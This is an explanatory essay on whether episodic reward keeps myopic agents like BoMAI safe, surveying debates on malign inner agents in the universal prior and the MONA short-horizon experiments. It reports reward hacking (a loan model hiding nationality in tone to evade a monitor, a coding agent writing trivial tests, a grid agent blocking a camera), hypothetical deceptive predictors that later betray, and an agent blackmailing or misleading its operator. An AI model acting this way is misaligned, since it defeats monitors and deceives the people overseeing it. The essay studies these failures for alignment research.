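# Can episodic reward stop long-term optimizers inside an agent's world-model from steering its actions?

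## What is a myopic agent, and what does its world-model do?

A myopic agent is a program that chooses its actions only for the reward it can collect within the current episode, a bounded period of interaction after which its score is final. AI safety researchers study such agents because of a long-standing worry that a sufficiently capable reward maximizer might do best by gaining power over the people who give out the reward. Gaining that power takes time, so an agent that ignores everything after the current episode has little reason to try.

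A myopic agent still needs a model to predict what its actions will lead to. This model is a program, possibly an enormous one, and the computation inside it doesn't have to stop at the end of the episode. It might contain a simulated agent with long-term goals. People disagree about whether episodic reward restrains such a simulated agent, and much of the disagreement is about a single design.

The design is BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, presented it as the first algorithm they knew of for a general intelligence that, in the long run, does not seek power. They had circulated the paper under the same title, with its proofs, the year before (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019). Cohen (2019) had earlier posted a draft, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, on an online forum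 and offered cash prizes for good comments. The largest prize, $120, went to Wei Dai for a comment about simulated aliens that predict accurately and have a short description. The objection is serious, and understanding it requires some familiarity with how the agent works.

### The parts of the agent

Suppose a woman enters a closed room, sits down at a computer terminal and asks an agent why her boiler keeps losing pressure. The agent prints an answer. She types a reply, along with a score between 0 and 1 for how helpful the answer seemed. They repeat this a few times, and then she leaves. She enters all the scores before she opens the door, so whether the boiler works the next morning doesn't affect them.

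BoMAI acts by displaying short texts on a screen, and it observes the texts that a human operator types back. Each reply comes with a reward between 0 and 1. The operator sits in a sealed room with BoMAI, and opening the door ends the episode.

The agent's *history* is everything it has printed and every reply and score it has received. The history runs across episodes, so when the next person sits down, the agent can still learn from the boiler conversation. Myopia limits what the agent aims at, but it doesn't erase the history between episodes.

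A *world-model*, or hypothesis, is a program that takes the history and a proposed action and returns probabilities for the next observation and reward. One hypothesis might give high scores to any answer with numbered steps. Another might give high scores only to answers that mention the pressure valve. The agent holds an infinite collection of these programs and gives each a starting weight, its *prior*, with all the weights adding up to 1. As replies come in, the agent shifts weight towards the programs that predicted them well. This is Bayes' rule:

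w(ν | h) = w(ν) · P(h | ν) / Σ w(ν′) · P(h | ν′)

Here ν (the Greek letter nu) is a hypothesis, h is the history, w(ν) is the prior weight, and P(h | ν) is the probability that ν gave to the replies and scores that arrived, given the actions taken. Dividing by the sum over every hypothesis ν′ in the collection makes the updated weights add up to 1. The updated weight, w(ν | h), is called the *posterior weight*.

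Suppose there were only two hypotheses. The first starts with weight 0.2 and gives step-by-step answers a 90% chance of a high score. The second starts with weight 0.8 and gives them a 30% chance. After two high-scoring step-by-step answers, the first has a weight of about 0.69 and the second about 0.31. How a program arrived at its 90% does not affect the update.

The standard theoretical choice for the starting weights is the *universal prior*, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff in 1964. It covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and favours shorter programs: each extra bit of length halves the weight, so a program twenty bits longer than another starts with about a millionth of its weight. If the world runs on computable rules, with chance allowed, then the true hypothesis is in the collection and enough evidence can give it the most weight. However, no algorithm can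 calculate the prior exactly, and a program's length depends on the language it is written in, although a translator of fixed length limits the disagreement between any two languages. BoMAI uses a related prior. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, an extended journal version of the work, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) describe a prior that favours programs with simple machinery and also penalises working memory, so that each additional memory cell available during an episode multiplies the weight by a constant below 1.

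### BoMAI's planning rule

The *planner* is the part of the agent that compares possible actions and takes the one with the highest predicted reward. At the start of each episode BoMAI picks out one hypothesis and then plans with it:

ν̂ = the hypothesis ν with the highest w(ν | h)

π\* = the policy π with the highest E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ | π, ν̂, h ]

The first line selects the *MAP model* (for "maximum a posteriori"), the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight given the history h before the episode. In the second line, m is the number of steps in the episode and r₁ to rₘ are its rewards. A policy π specifies an action for every turn the conversation might take. For example, it might specify suggesting the valve if she says she has already bled the radiators. E is the expected value when π chooses the actions and ν̂ generates the replies and scores. If two policies tie, either can be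 used.

BoMAI's rule is myopic only in that its sum ends at rₘ. The agent leaves out later rewards entirely rather than discounting them.

Hutter's earlier agent AIXI, from which BoMAI descends, uses all its hypotheses at once. It plans on a *mixture*, in which each hypothesis contributes its predictions in proportion to its posterior weight. The two methods can recommend different actions on the same evidence, as an invented case shows. Three hypotheses predict the score that each of two answers would get:

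| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | "Bleed the radiators" | "Replace the valve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weighted mixture | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

An agent that plans on the mixture tells her to replace the valve. A MAP agent uses only hypothesis A and tells her to bleed the radiators, even though hypotheses with 60% of the weight predict that this answer will be received badly. With more data the two agents' plans tend to become more alike, since both methods come to predict accurately on the actions the agent actually takes. But a MAP agent still plans with only one program at any given moment. This makes it easier to prove things about, because a theorem about BoMAI's plans only has to describe the most probable program.

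BoMAI is a theoretical design that no computer could run. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable", and it is also uncomputable. Some programs in the collection will at some point compute forever without asking for the next action. BoMAI's definition treats such a program as predicting an empty reply and zero reward from then on. Applying this rule exactly would require knowing which programs these are, which is a version of the halting problem, and no algorithm can solve that in general. Cohen and colleagues defend studying BoMAI by comparing it with minimax, the idealized method of game play that came long before programs that could play Go well. Their theorems are about the ideal BoMAI, so anyone who builds an approximation will have to check which theorems still hold.

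### Which predictions meet the evidence

Bayes' rule can test a prediction only when the outcome is observed. The agent told the woman to bleed her radiators, she scored that answer 0.7, and each hypothesis gained or lost weight according to the probability it had assigned to 0.7. Each hypothesis also predicted her score for the answer about the valve, but the agent never gave that answer, so there was no score to test those predictions against.

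Predictions about actions the agent takes are *on-policy*, and predictions about actions it does not take are *off-policy*. Cohen wrote in the forum discussion that "the off-policy predictions don't get tested," but the planner depends on them because it chooses an action by comparing the predicted rewards of all its options. An over-optimistic prediction tends to get corrected, because the planner tries the action and receives a lower score than predicted. An over-pessimistic one can last indefinitely. If ν̂ wrongly predicts a score of 0 for the valve answer, the planner avoids that answer, so the mistake never counts against the hypothesis.

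BoMAI has a partial remedy. In some episodes, chosen at random, a human *mentor* takes over and picks every action. The mentor is a different person from the operator who does the scoring. These exploratory episodes test predictions about actions that the planner would have passed over, provided the mentor sees fit to try them. The chance that a given episode is exploratory follows a formula:

p = min{ 1, η · IG }

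IG, the expected information gain, measures how far the agent expects its weights to move if the mentor runs the episode. The agent assigns these weights to hypotheses about the world and about how the mentor behaves. The constant η (eta) sets how readily the agent calls for help. Every hypothesis contributes to this calculation in proportion to its weight, so the mixture that BoMAI ignores when it plans still helps decide when the mentor steps in.

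In the discussion, Cohen gave two reasons for using a human explorer. The first is that BoMAI eventually does at least as well as its explorer, so a competent one sets a useful minimum level of performance. The second is that a machine that explored purely out of curiosity would be dangerous, because it would try to do everything once, including killing everyone in case that produced high reward.

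The mentor's share of the work shrinks over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that if p is the probability of exploring in an episode, the expected sum of p² over all episodes is finite. The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can only learn a finite amount. An episode's expected information gain is at least IG times p, and p is at most η times IG, so each episode is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty by at least an amount proportional to p². It follows that p falls towards zero. The mentor's visits may still continue forever. If p fell as 1/i, where i is the number of the episode, the sum of p² would be finite, but the visits would go on at longer and longer intervals. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the people in charge could dismiss the mentor once they are happy with the agent's performance, and give up the guarantee of further improvement.

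Two further theorems describe the effect on prediction. They assume that the true description of the world is among the agent's hypotheses and that the mentor's true policy is among those the agent considers. Then, with probability 1, the MAP model's predictions for an episode approach the true probabilities, both when BoMAI's own policy chooses the actions and when the mentor's does. From this, Cohen and colleagues derive their performance guarantee that BoMAI ends up collecting at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. Neither theorem covers an answer that neither the agent nor the mentor would ever give, and the MAP model's prediction for such an answer can stay wrong forever.

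### The planner's horizon and the program's contents

The planner's objective is the sum of m rewards, which gives it a horizon. A hypothesis has no objective or horizon. It is a program that maps histories and actions to probabilities, and its definition specifies only those inputs and outputs. Cohen and colleagues therefore treat the world-model as a black box, and warn that it need not contain anything a person would recognize as a picture of the world.

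Many different programs can produce the same outputs. One could predict the woman's scores from a table of earlier scores, while another could simulate her and the room in great detail. The second program would contain an agent with a long horizon, because the woman wants a warm house all winter, and that is part of why she scores answers as she does. Any accurate model of a person includes that person's plans, and ending the episode at the door does not remove them from the simulation.

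A third program could simulate a different world, in which some intelligent being has worked out that its predictions feed a planner elsewhere. Such a being is an *inner agent*, meaning a goal-directed agent simulated inside a hypothesis (the literature often says "consequentialist"). It might make honest predictions for a long time, because they increase the hypothesis's weight, and later skew them to bring about something it wants in the real world. A hypothesis with an inner agent that does this is a *manipulative hypothesis*, usually called "malign" in the literature. Researchers disagree about how likely such a program is to get a high weight.

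How much weight a manipulative hypothesis needs depends on whether the agent plans with a mixture or with the MAP hypothesis. In a mixture, a hypothesis with a modest share can tilt the averages, and several with similar aims can tilt them together. Cohen was willing to bet that inner agents with a combined tenth of the posterior, or even a fiftieth, could take over the world through an agent that planned with a mixture. Under MAP planning they cannot combine their shares, because the agent uses only the hypothesis with the most weight. The commenter debating Cohen did not see how that helped, since any good reason to expect inner agents in a mixture also suggests that the single best program will contain one. Both points seem right but incomplete. MAP planning makes it harder for a manipulative hypothesis to influence the agent, but one that ranks first determines the agent's plans alone,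 as hypothesis A did with 40% of the weight.

All of this can happen while the planner stays myopic. Cohen remarked in the same discussion that, for any given world-model, episode 117 is just a string of actions on the program's input tape and a string of observations and rewards on its output tape. The planner adds up the rewards on that stretch of tape and ignores the rest. If the program that wrote them contains an inner agent, the planner still chooses the policy with the highest predicted score for the present conversation, but the predicted scores may come from an agent whose plans extend far beyond that conversation.

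## What does caring only about the current episode rule out?

Suppose for now that BoMAI's world-model is accurate and no inner agent is shaping its predictions. An ordinary reward maximizer would be dangerous even under these conditions. Cohen and colleagues use AIXI to show why. One of its hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. That hypothesis is true, so with experience it will probably come to dominate the others. AIXI also counts rewards far into the future, so if some plan would let it take over the world and keep its reward at the maximum, it will find that plan and carry it out.

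The general form of this worry is Steve Omohundro's *instrumental convergence thesis* of 2008, which holds that an agent with a goal is likely to seek power, because power makes almost any goal easier to reach. Cohen and colleagues offer BoMAI as an exception. Their argument has four steps:

1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximize the reward of the current episode.
2. Its actions cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, which ends the episode.
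3. By then the operator has already given all the rewards for that episode.
4. So no change in the outside world can help BoMAI get more reward in the current episode.

They call an act *instrumentally useful* if it could help an agent attain its goal, and they call an agent *unambitious* if affecting the outside world is not instrumentally useful to it.

Cohen and colleagues say that even an omniscient BoMAI, one that saw exactly how to hijack its reward, would carry on with its task, so the argument doesn't depend on BoMAI being weak or ignorant. Unlike AIXI, which becomes dangerous when it learns the truth about the key, BoMAI has no use for outside power once it learns the truth about the door.

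Steps 2 and 3 depend on how the room is built. It has one door, no information can get out while the door is closed, and the computer has no connection to any network. When someone presses the button to open the door, the episode is completed first, with an empty reply and a reward of 0 for each remaining step, and then the door opens. So if the woman with the boiler gets bored after six exchanges out of ten, the last four get a reward of 0 before she can leave. This gives BoMAI a reason to keep her in the room until the tenth exchange. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI may seek this kind of power, since it doesn't extend outside the room.

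A short horizon would rule out much less without the room. An agent with a network connection could act on the outside world at step two and benefit at step nine of the same episode. Cohen and colleagues discuss a variant of BoMAI that earns its score by improving the operator's forecasts. Without the room, they write, this agent would have an incentive to gain power and then replace the operator with a better forecaster.

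### The causal diagram

Cohen and colleagues draw the setup as a *causal influence diagram*, a graph in which arrows run from each decision or event to whatever it directly affects. For two consecutive episodes, the part that matters here looks like this:

action in episode 8 → room in episode 8 → rewards of episode 8

room in episode 8 → outside world → room in episode 9 → rewards of episode 9

The outside world comes between the two episodes because that is the only time anyone can walk through the door.

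Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in diagrams with a single decision, an agent has an incentive to control something exactly when a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to a reward it is maximizing. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies this result to training with short horizons. BoMAI's decision is its choice of policy at the start of episode 8. A path leads from that decision through the outside world to the rewards of episode 9, but the planner leaves those rewards out of its sum, and no path through the outside world reaches the rewards of episode 8.

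This is what Cohen and colleagues mean when they write that BoMAI has no incentive to intervene on the outside world. Even if the planner had direct control of everything beyond the door, it could not use that control to raise its expected reward. BoMAI may still know a lot about the outside world. Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced agent to infer that the outside world exists without observing it.

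The same test shows where BoMAI does have incentives. Its actions affect the rewards of episode 8 through what happens in the room, where the operator is. Her mood, patience and beliefs about boilers all affect the score she types, so the planner has reason to influence them.

### Incentives and after-effects

When the woman leaves the room, she remembers what she has read. If BoMAI told her to replace the valve, she may go home and do it, and her kitchen may flood. The flood is an *after-effect*, a consequence of the episode's actions that occurs after the rewards are final. The room doesn't prevent after-effects, and it shouldn't, because an agent whose answers changed nothing outside would be useless. The argument for myopia is only that BoMAI doesn't choose an answer for the sake of its after-effects.

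BoMAI doesn't avoid an answer because of its effects after the episode. Suppose two answers both have a predicted score of 0.9, but one leads to a flooded kitchen a week later. The planning rule treats this as a tie, so BoMAI may print either. If the flooding answer sounds a little more confident and has a predicted score of 0.91, BoMAI prints it. Cohen and colleagues concede that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and that the rewards favour correct answers only as far as the operator can recognize them.

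They don't regard this kind of deception as dangerous, so they are willing to let people deal with it by trial and error, a method they reject for failures that threaten human existence. When a proposal is faulty, a better-informed team can evaluate the next one, then spend another episode asking BoMAI for the best argument that it will fail. This seems fine for boilers, but less reassuring for questions where acting on one wrong answer could do great damage.

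Cohen and colleagues worry more about blackmail. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless the operator enters high scores. The threat would work during the episode, through her beliefs, so nothing in the diagram rules it out. BoMAI would also have no incentive to call off the damage afterwards, since it doesn't care what happens outside. They give two reasons for thinking this is not extremely dangerous. BoMAI can reach the outside world only if the operator acts as its agent, "knowingly or unknowingly," so she can defeat any threat by doing nothing once she leaves. And a threat of existential catastrophe is probably not the most credible one available. The first reason relies on the operator doing something difficult. If she might be helping unknowingly, she can't tell which of her actions to avoid, and doing nothing at all is hard to keep up.

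Still, it helps if a planner is indifferent to what happens after the episode. Many possible answers would please the woman, and very few of them would help a computer gain power. A planner with no preference among their after-effects will choose a dangerous answer only by accident, whereas an inner agent in the world-model that did have such a preference could choose one deliberately.

### When the reward is whatever the memory holds

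The causal diagram describes the real room, but the planner acts on what its world-model predicts. Cohen and colleagues call the setup "properly unambitious" because outside power is in fact useless there. They add that BoMAI will be unambitious only if its world-model also represents outside power as useless. With learning, the MAP model becomes accurate about the actions BoMAI takes, but they point out a case in which that accuracy is not enough.

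When the operator types 0.7, the computer stores the number in a memory cell. One hypothesis, T, identifies the reward with the number she types. Another, M, identifies it with the number that the cell ends up holding, including any change made after she has left. As long as nobody tampers with the cell, the two numbers are the same, so T and M give the same probability to everything that BoMAI observes. Bayes' rule then leaves their relative weight where it started:

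w(T | h) / w(M | h) = w(T) / w(M)

A million episodes without tampering would not change this ratio. The two hypotheses disagree only about actions that BoMAI has not yet taken, as in this invented case:

| Possible answer | Reward predicted by T | Reward predicted by M |
|---|---|---|
| "Bleed the radiators" | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Advice that tricks her into starting a process, after she leaves, that sets the stored score to 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

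The planner tells her to bleed the radiators if T is the MAP model, and tries to get the memory changed if M is.

BoMAI is equally myopic in either case, but under M, events after the door opens help determine the size of the current episode's rewards. The planner's horizon limits which rewards it counts, but not when their values are determined. In a causal diagram of the world as M describes it, an arrow runs from the outside world to the rewards of episode 8. This arrow completes the path and restores the incentive to gain outside power. Cohen and colleagues conclude that "nice" properties of a causal diagram don't guarantee that the agent behaves nicely.

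None of this requires an inner agent. M could be a plain simulation of the room, the computer and the street outside, with no goals of its own. Its predictions might also be correct. If BoMAI reads its history from the same memory, successful tampering would leave that history full of the high scores M predicted, and BoMAI would give M more weight.

Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would become unambitious early on, simply from believing that it gets no more reward once somebody opens the door. They expect it to learn this quickly, perhaps during episodes that the mentor runs, and well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. The timing is plausible, but the evidence can't separate T from M. When the operator leaves early, the remaining steps score 0, and M predicts this as well as T does unless somebody changes the stored zeros later. Any preference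 for T therefore has to come from the prior, which is why BoMAI penalizes working memory.

### MONA, an experiment with short horizons

Nobody can run BoMAI, but researchers can train real systems with short horizons. Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, did this with a method they call Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. They wanted to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such strategies because it gives early steps credit for the later rewards they make possible. Leaving out discounting, the two training objectives are:

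Ordinary training: choose action i to maximize rᵢ + E[ rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T ]

MONA: choose action i to maximize rᵢ + Aᵢ

Here rᵢ is the immediate reward, T is the last step of the episode, and Aᵢ is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. A MONA agent can still learn to take actions that are useful later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would be.

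MONA's horizon is a single step, while BoMAI's is a whole episode, and MONA has no sealed room. By the same path test, a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but nothing later. It still has a reason to make a bad action look good to the overseer.

In one experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based on its own summary. A monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The rewarded decision earned 1 and any other earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

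With ordinary training the model beat that ceiling, even though its penalties from the monitor were close to zero. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more harshly when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the swap did not affect its score. Both models had received the same rewards and penalties, and differed only in whether training passed the reward for the decision back to the summary.

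A coding experiment gave a similar result. The model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that was scored on those tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then submitting a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a function that sorted the list. MONA earned less reward during training, but its code did better on tests the researchers had held back.

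The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from data that the MONA team had released. Heath also tried replacing the exact approval signal, which the original team had computed from an ideal policy, with classifiers trained on examples:

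| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and as Heath notes, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The first two rows are much stronger evidence about the effect of the training objective. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from an agent that already cheated every time, and the training stopped the cheating. So MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering how to cheat.

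One of their variations resembles the memory-tampering problem. In the loan task, they gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the decision, and used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent being trained still had a horizon of one step, but it learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy. A short horizon can't remove an incentive that comes from the current step's reward, and here that reward included an approval that depended on what happened next.

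Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning gives for multi-step hacks, but that the trained agent might carry them out anyway. For example, a model that developers have given a "character" may pursue strategies that MONA training never encouraged. A short training horizon doesn't force short-sighted behaviour either. Language models trained to predict one token at a time still write coherent paragraphs.

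The experiments also had no counterpart to BoMAI's hypotheses. In the main Camera Dropbox runs, the agent planned with the exact rules of the grid, so it had no learned world-model that could have contained an inner agent. The language models learned directly which text to produce, without a separate planner that used a predictor to compare options. MONA provides good evidence that shortening the horizon changes what training rewards, but almost none about whether a learned predictor could have long-term goals of its own.

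## Why would a good predictive hypothesis contain an agent with long-term goals?

The best-known argument for expecting inner agents in a world-model concerns short programs. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published it in 2016 as *What does the universal prior actually look like?* He imagined an AI that uses the universal prior to predict the next bits from a camera, while people base economically important decisions on its predictions. He argued that much of the weight would go to programs that simulate whole civilizations, some of which are deliberately predicting the camera's output.

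This seems a roundabout way to predict a camera, but the shortest program can be a roundabout one. Xu, who restated the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), explains why with a joke programming language. The language ignores any letter that doesn't appear ten times in a row, so programs in it are very long. But one command runs a piece of text as ordinary Python. The shortest way to write almost any long program is therefore to spell out that command, with every letter repeated, and write the rest in Python. If the joke language had a security feature that Python lacks, its shortest programs would bypass it. Christiano claims that the shortest program that predicts well may similarly rely on somebody else to do the predicting.

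### From a simple universe to a false prediction

The universal prior ignores running time, so a short program can have high weight even if it takes longer than the age of our universe to produce its first prediction. Such a program has time to simulate another universe from the beginning.

Xu's example of a simple universe is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. In contests to write the shortest code, programmers have written it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows another 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 bytes for a rule that reads predictions off the grid, and estimates a total of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The 8 bytes are the weakest part of this estimate. People have found a ten-cell pattern that grows forever and, in a related game, a twelve-cell pattern that copies itself,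 but neither is close to intelligent life.

Suppose life evolves in some universe like this and spreads until it controls most of what happens there. Its scientists discover that a very short program would generate their physics. They realize that anyone using the universal prior gives some weight to programs that run their universe and print part of it as predictions.

A program's read-out rule determines which part of a universe it prints. For our own universe, Xu imagines a program that prints a 1 every hour from the year 2100 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon, and a 0 otherwise. Someone could control that program's predictions by moving iron. This rule is too complicated to have much weight, so a universe's inhabitants would look for the simplest read-out rules they can influence, and could send the same message through many of them at once.

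On Christiano's account, they decide what to send by simulating other civilizations and choosing at random an occasion when somebody uses the universal prior to make an important decision. They then send the data that this predictor would be receiving. Usually they choose someone else's data, which doesn't match our camera's. But their universe can include chance, so the hypothesis as a whole gives some probability to the case in which they choose our camera. If that probability is one in a thousand, it penalizes the hypothesis as much as making the program about ten bits longer.

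The inhabitants can reduce the number of bits needed to specify their hypothesis by ignoring predictors they have no use for. They don't care about worlds without computers, or about predictors whose programming language makes the inhabitants' universe long to describe. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable language, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases would save 20 to 30 bits for the language and another 10 for the importance. This kind of saving is known as the *anthropic update*.

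Finally, once the program has a high weight, the inhabitants send a false prediction when it will change a decision in their favour. This plan requires long-term goals because it might take billions of years of research and its only benefit is in another universe. An agent that cared only about its next hour would never start. Some civilizations might predict honestly forever, as Christiano expects, perhaps because they value good predictions for their own sake. But many different long-term goals give an agent the same reason to predict well at first.

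Civilizations might not try to influence predictions this way, because simulating other civilizations takes a lot of resources and rivals might push the same prediction in opposite directions. Xu replies that the resources needed are largely fixed and the effort could bring benefits in many universes, and that rivals could take turns by lottery or strike bargains. These replies are speculative, but Christiano's argument doesn't require the behaviour to be common. If only one civilization in a thousand tries it, the hypothesis takes another ten bits to specify.

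### The fast approximation and its inventor

BoMAI's prior penalized long running times, so one might expect it to rule out giant simulations. The version Cohen posted in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* predates the memory penalty in the published papers. That version multiplied a hypothesis's weight by β, a constant below 1, for every step of computation the hypothesis could use in an episode.

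Wei Dai pointed out that this penalty also falls on the honest hypothesis. As far as anyone knows, an ordinary computer needs exponentially long to simulate quantum physics in general, so an exact simulation of the operator and her room would start with almost no weight. The top hypothesis might instead simulate an alien superintelligence that had invented fast ways to predict her. Cohen replied that running the aliens' method directly would be faster than simulating aliens who run it and later betray the agent. Wei Dai agreed about the speed but thought the program with the aliens might be shorter. For example, a program to get a robot off a deserted planet and over to another star could spell out every invention needed along the way, but it would probably take less code to write an intelligent agent that wants to get there.

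Christiano put the point in bits, for which Cohen awarded a $35 prize. Suppose that physics takes n bits to specify, and that a fast, usable approximation takes N bits to write out, where N is much larger than n. A reasoner who has the physics can work out the approximation, so a program that contains the reasoner doesn't need the N bits. Here is the comparison with invented numbers, n = 1,000 and N = 10,000:

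| How the program gets its fast approximation | Bits |
|---|---|
| It lists every shortcut | 10,000 |
| It simulates a reasoner who works them out: physics (1,000) plus the reasoner and its universe (300) | 1,300 |
| It runs a search procedure with no agent in it: physics (1,000) plus the procedure (200) | 1,200 |

The reasoner is 8,700 bits shorter than the list of shortcuts, and it would still be far shorter if the 300 were changed to 3,000. Christiano's comparison therefore works well against programs that list their shortcuts, but it doesn't help against the agent-free search procedure. With these numbers, the search has 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the reasoner. If the search took 400 bits instead of 200, the reasoner would have 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the search. This comparison depends on whether an agent or an agent-free procedure is the shorter way to do science, and no longer on N.

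Christiano noticed that the prior also contains programs that do science in order to predict well. He and Wei Dai expected these programs to dominate, and thought they might well be agents with goals of their own. Cohen answered that "predict well" must be shorter than "predict well, then betray". That is true if the betrayal is an extra instruction added to an otherwise identical program. But Xu points out that a separate instruction isn't necessary, because the same goal may lead an agent to predict well while that helps and to stop when it no longer does. Cohen therefore needs the stronger claim that some program without a goal predicts equally well and is shorter than any program containing such an agent.

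Cohen suggested a program that searches for the best approximation to physics within a limit on computing steps. Such a program is short, but Christiano objected that a brute-force search would be so slow that the time penalty would rule it out. He asked for a specific search procedure that no agent could match on both length and speed. Cohen didn't have one, but thought one probably existed, since the powerful algorithms people have found useful tend to have short descriptions.

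Cohen also expected simulated civilizations to be slow. If a program simulates a world where somebody builds a computer and runs a prediction method on it, each step of the method takes many steps of the program. Cohen was 75% confident that the slowdown would be egregious and 97% confident that it would be at least a factor of two. The effect of the slowdown depends on β. A million extra steps per episode add a penalty of about 1,440 bits if β = 0.999, which would more than double the reasoner's 1,300, but only about a thousandth of a bit if β = 0.999999999. Wei Dai argued that an accurate but slow world-model would win in a reasonable time only if β were very close to 1, in which case the penalty on a slow civilization would hardly matter either.

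The draft's prior also had a loophole, because it penalized a hypothesis for its running time but not for the time needed to generate its code. Christiano noticed that a short program could therefore avoid most of the penalty by computing its predictions in advance and storing them in a table. Cohen agreed, and estimated the chance that inner agents would dominate this prior at some stage at about one in five. Cohen called that very high for practical purposes and then replaced the prior.

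### Can the inhabitants know what their universe prints?

In 2021 Cohen challenged an earlier step of Christiano's argument, in which the inhabitants choose what to send. Cohen modelled a hypothesis as a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The inhabitants live in the patterns on its work tapes. The machine writes its predictions on a separate output tape that it can never read, so nothing on that tape can affect what the inhabitants observe.

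The inhabitants therefore can't learn how their behaviour affects the output. For every machine that prints a 1 in some circumstance, there is an equally simple one that prints a 0. In Cohen's example, a fairly small machine has 80 output instructions with three options each, giving 3⁸⁰ (about 10³⁸) possible read-out rules. The inhabitants might pick out a special-looking place and send signals from it, but Cohen saw no reason to think that the output depends on that place. And if they suspect that they exist only because their universe has predicted someone's data correctly so far, they have a good reason to leave everything as it is, because a false prediction could end the simulation.

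Christiano accepted that the inhabitants would never find out whether their signals worked, but didn't think they needed to. The same inhabitants exist in many machines with different read-out rules, and they only have to influence some of those machines. The honest hypothesis also needs an unusual rule, one that reads the data from a particular camera on Earth. The inhabitants' signal could be easier to find from outside the universe because they can design it for that purpose, which nobody does with a camera. Christiano supposed, for illustration, that 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the rules read the camera, while 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ read the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilization could arrange. A signal sent through those events would reach 2⁴⁰⁰ times as much weight as the camera does.

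This seems to answer Cohen's objection that the inhabitants are acting blindly, but it leaves out part of their cost. They also have to choose our camera's data to send, out of all the data streams they might want to influence. Cohen therefore compared them with a program that has no inhabitants and simply samples data streams that are important to somebody's decisions. Both programs then need the same luck to arrive at our camera, and that cost cancels. For the rest, Cohen gave rough guesses:

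| What the program has to specify | Bits |
|---|---|
| Agents with goals emerge | 18 |
| The output hasn't started before they do | 18 |
| They guess correctly how to control it | 40 |
| They decide to send important data streams | 15 |
| They decide to deviate later | 5 |
| **Total with inhabitants** | **96** |
| **Sampling important data streams directly** | **30** |

A difference of 66 bits gives the direct program about 70 billion billion times the weight. But Cohen's guesses had wide ranges, which add up to 47 to 277 bits with inhabitants and 18 to 100 without. Christiano thought the first three lines were too high, because a program could scan many possible universes for patterns that somebody seems to have made to be found. Cohen agreed that this would save a significant number of bits. Cohen's very preliminary guess was that the number of bits needed to scan for such signals is within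 8 to 15 of the number needed to scan for important data streams. Christiano still thought it extremely likely that the signals would be easier to specify than the data streams.

### The Cartesian demon

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, gave the argument a new name, the Cartesian Demon Argument, after Descartes' worry that a demon might be producing everything he saw. They were defending systems that learn to predict what a human would do, but their reply concerns the weights of hypotheses in general. They compare three explanations of a set of human actions:

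- The data come from a particular place on Earth.
- The data come from a random "important and exploitable" world, which happens to be Earth, and from a particular place in it.
- Intelligent beings are temporarily broadcasting data from a random important and exploitable world, which happens to be Earth, and from a particular place in it.

Cohen and Hutter argue that sampling such worlds directly must be simpler than simulating beings who decide to sample them, at least for a while. The beings would also have to be willing to spend the resources without ever learning whether it worked.

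They also argue that Christiano's original case contains a mistake. Christiano began by observing that specifying the camera's location takes many bits, which seems to leave room for a shorter explanation. But the inhabitants also have to pick out that location when they choose what to broadcast, so both explanations need those bits. This objection seems right, and it removes much of the argument's initial appeal. Christiano can still say that the inhabitants choose only among places that matter. If one data stream in a quadrillion is worth influencing, ignoring the others saves about 50 bits. A direct program saves those bits only if it contains a definition of importance.

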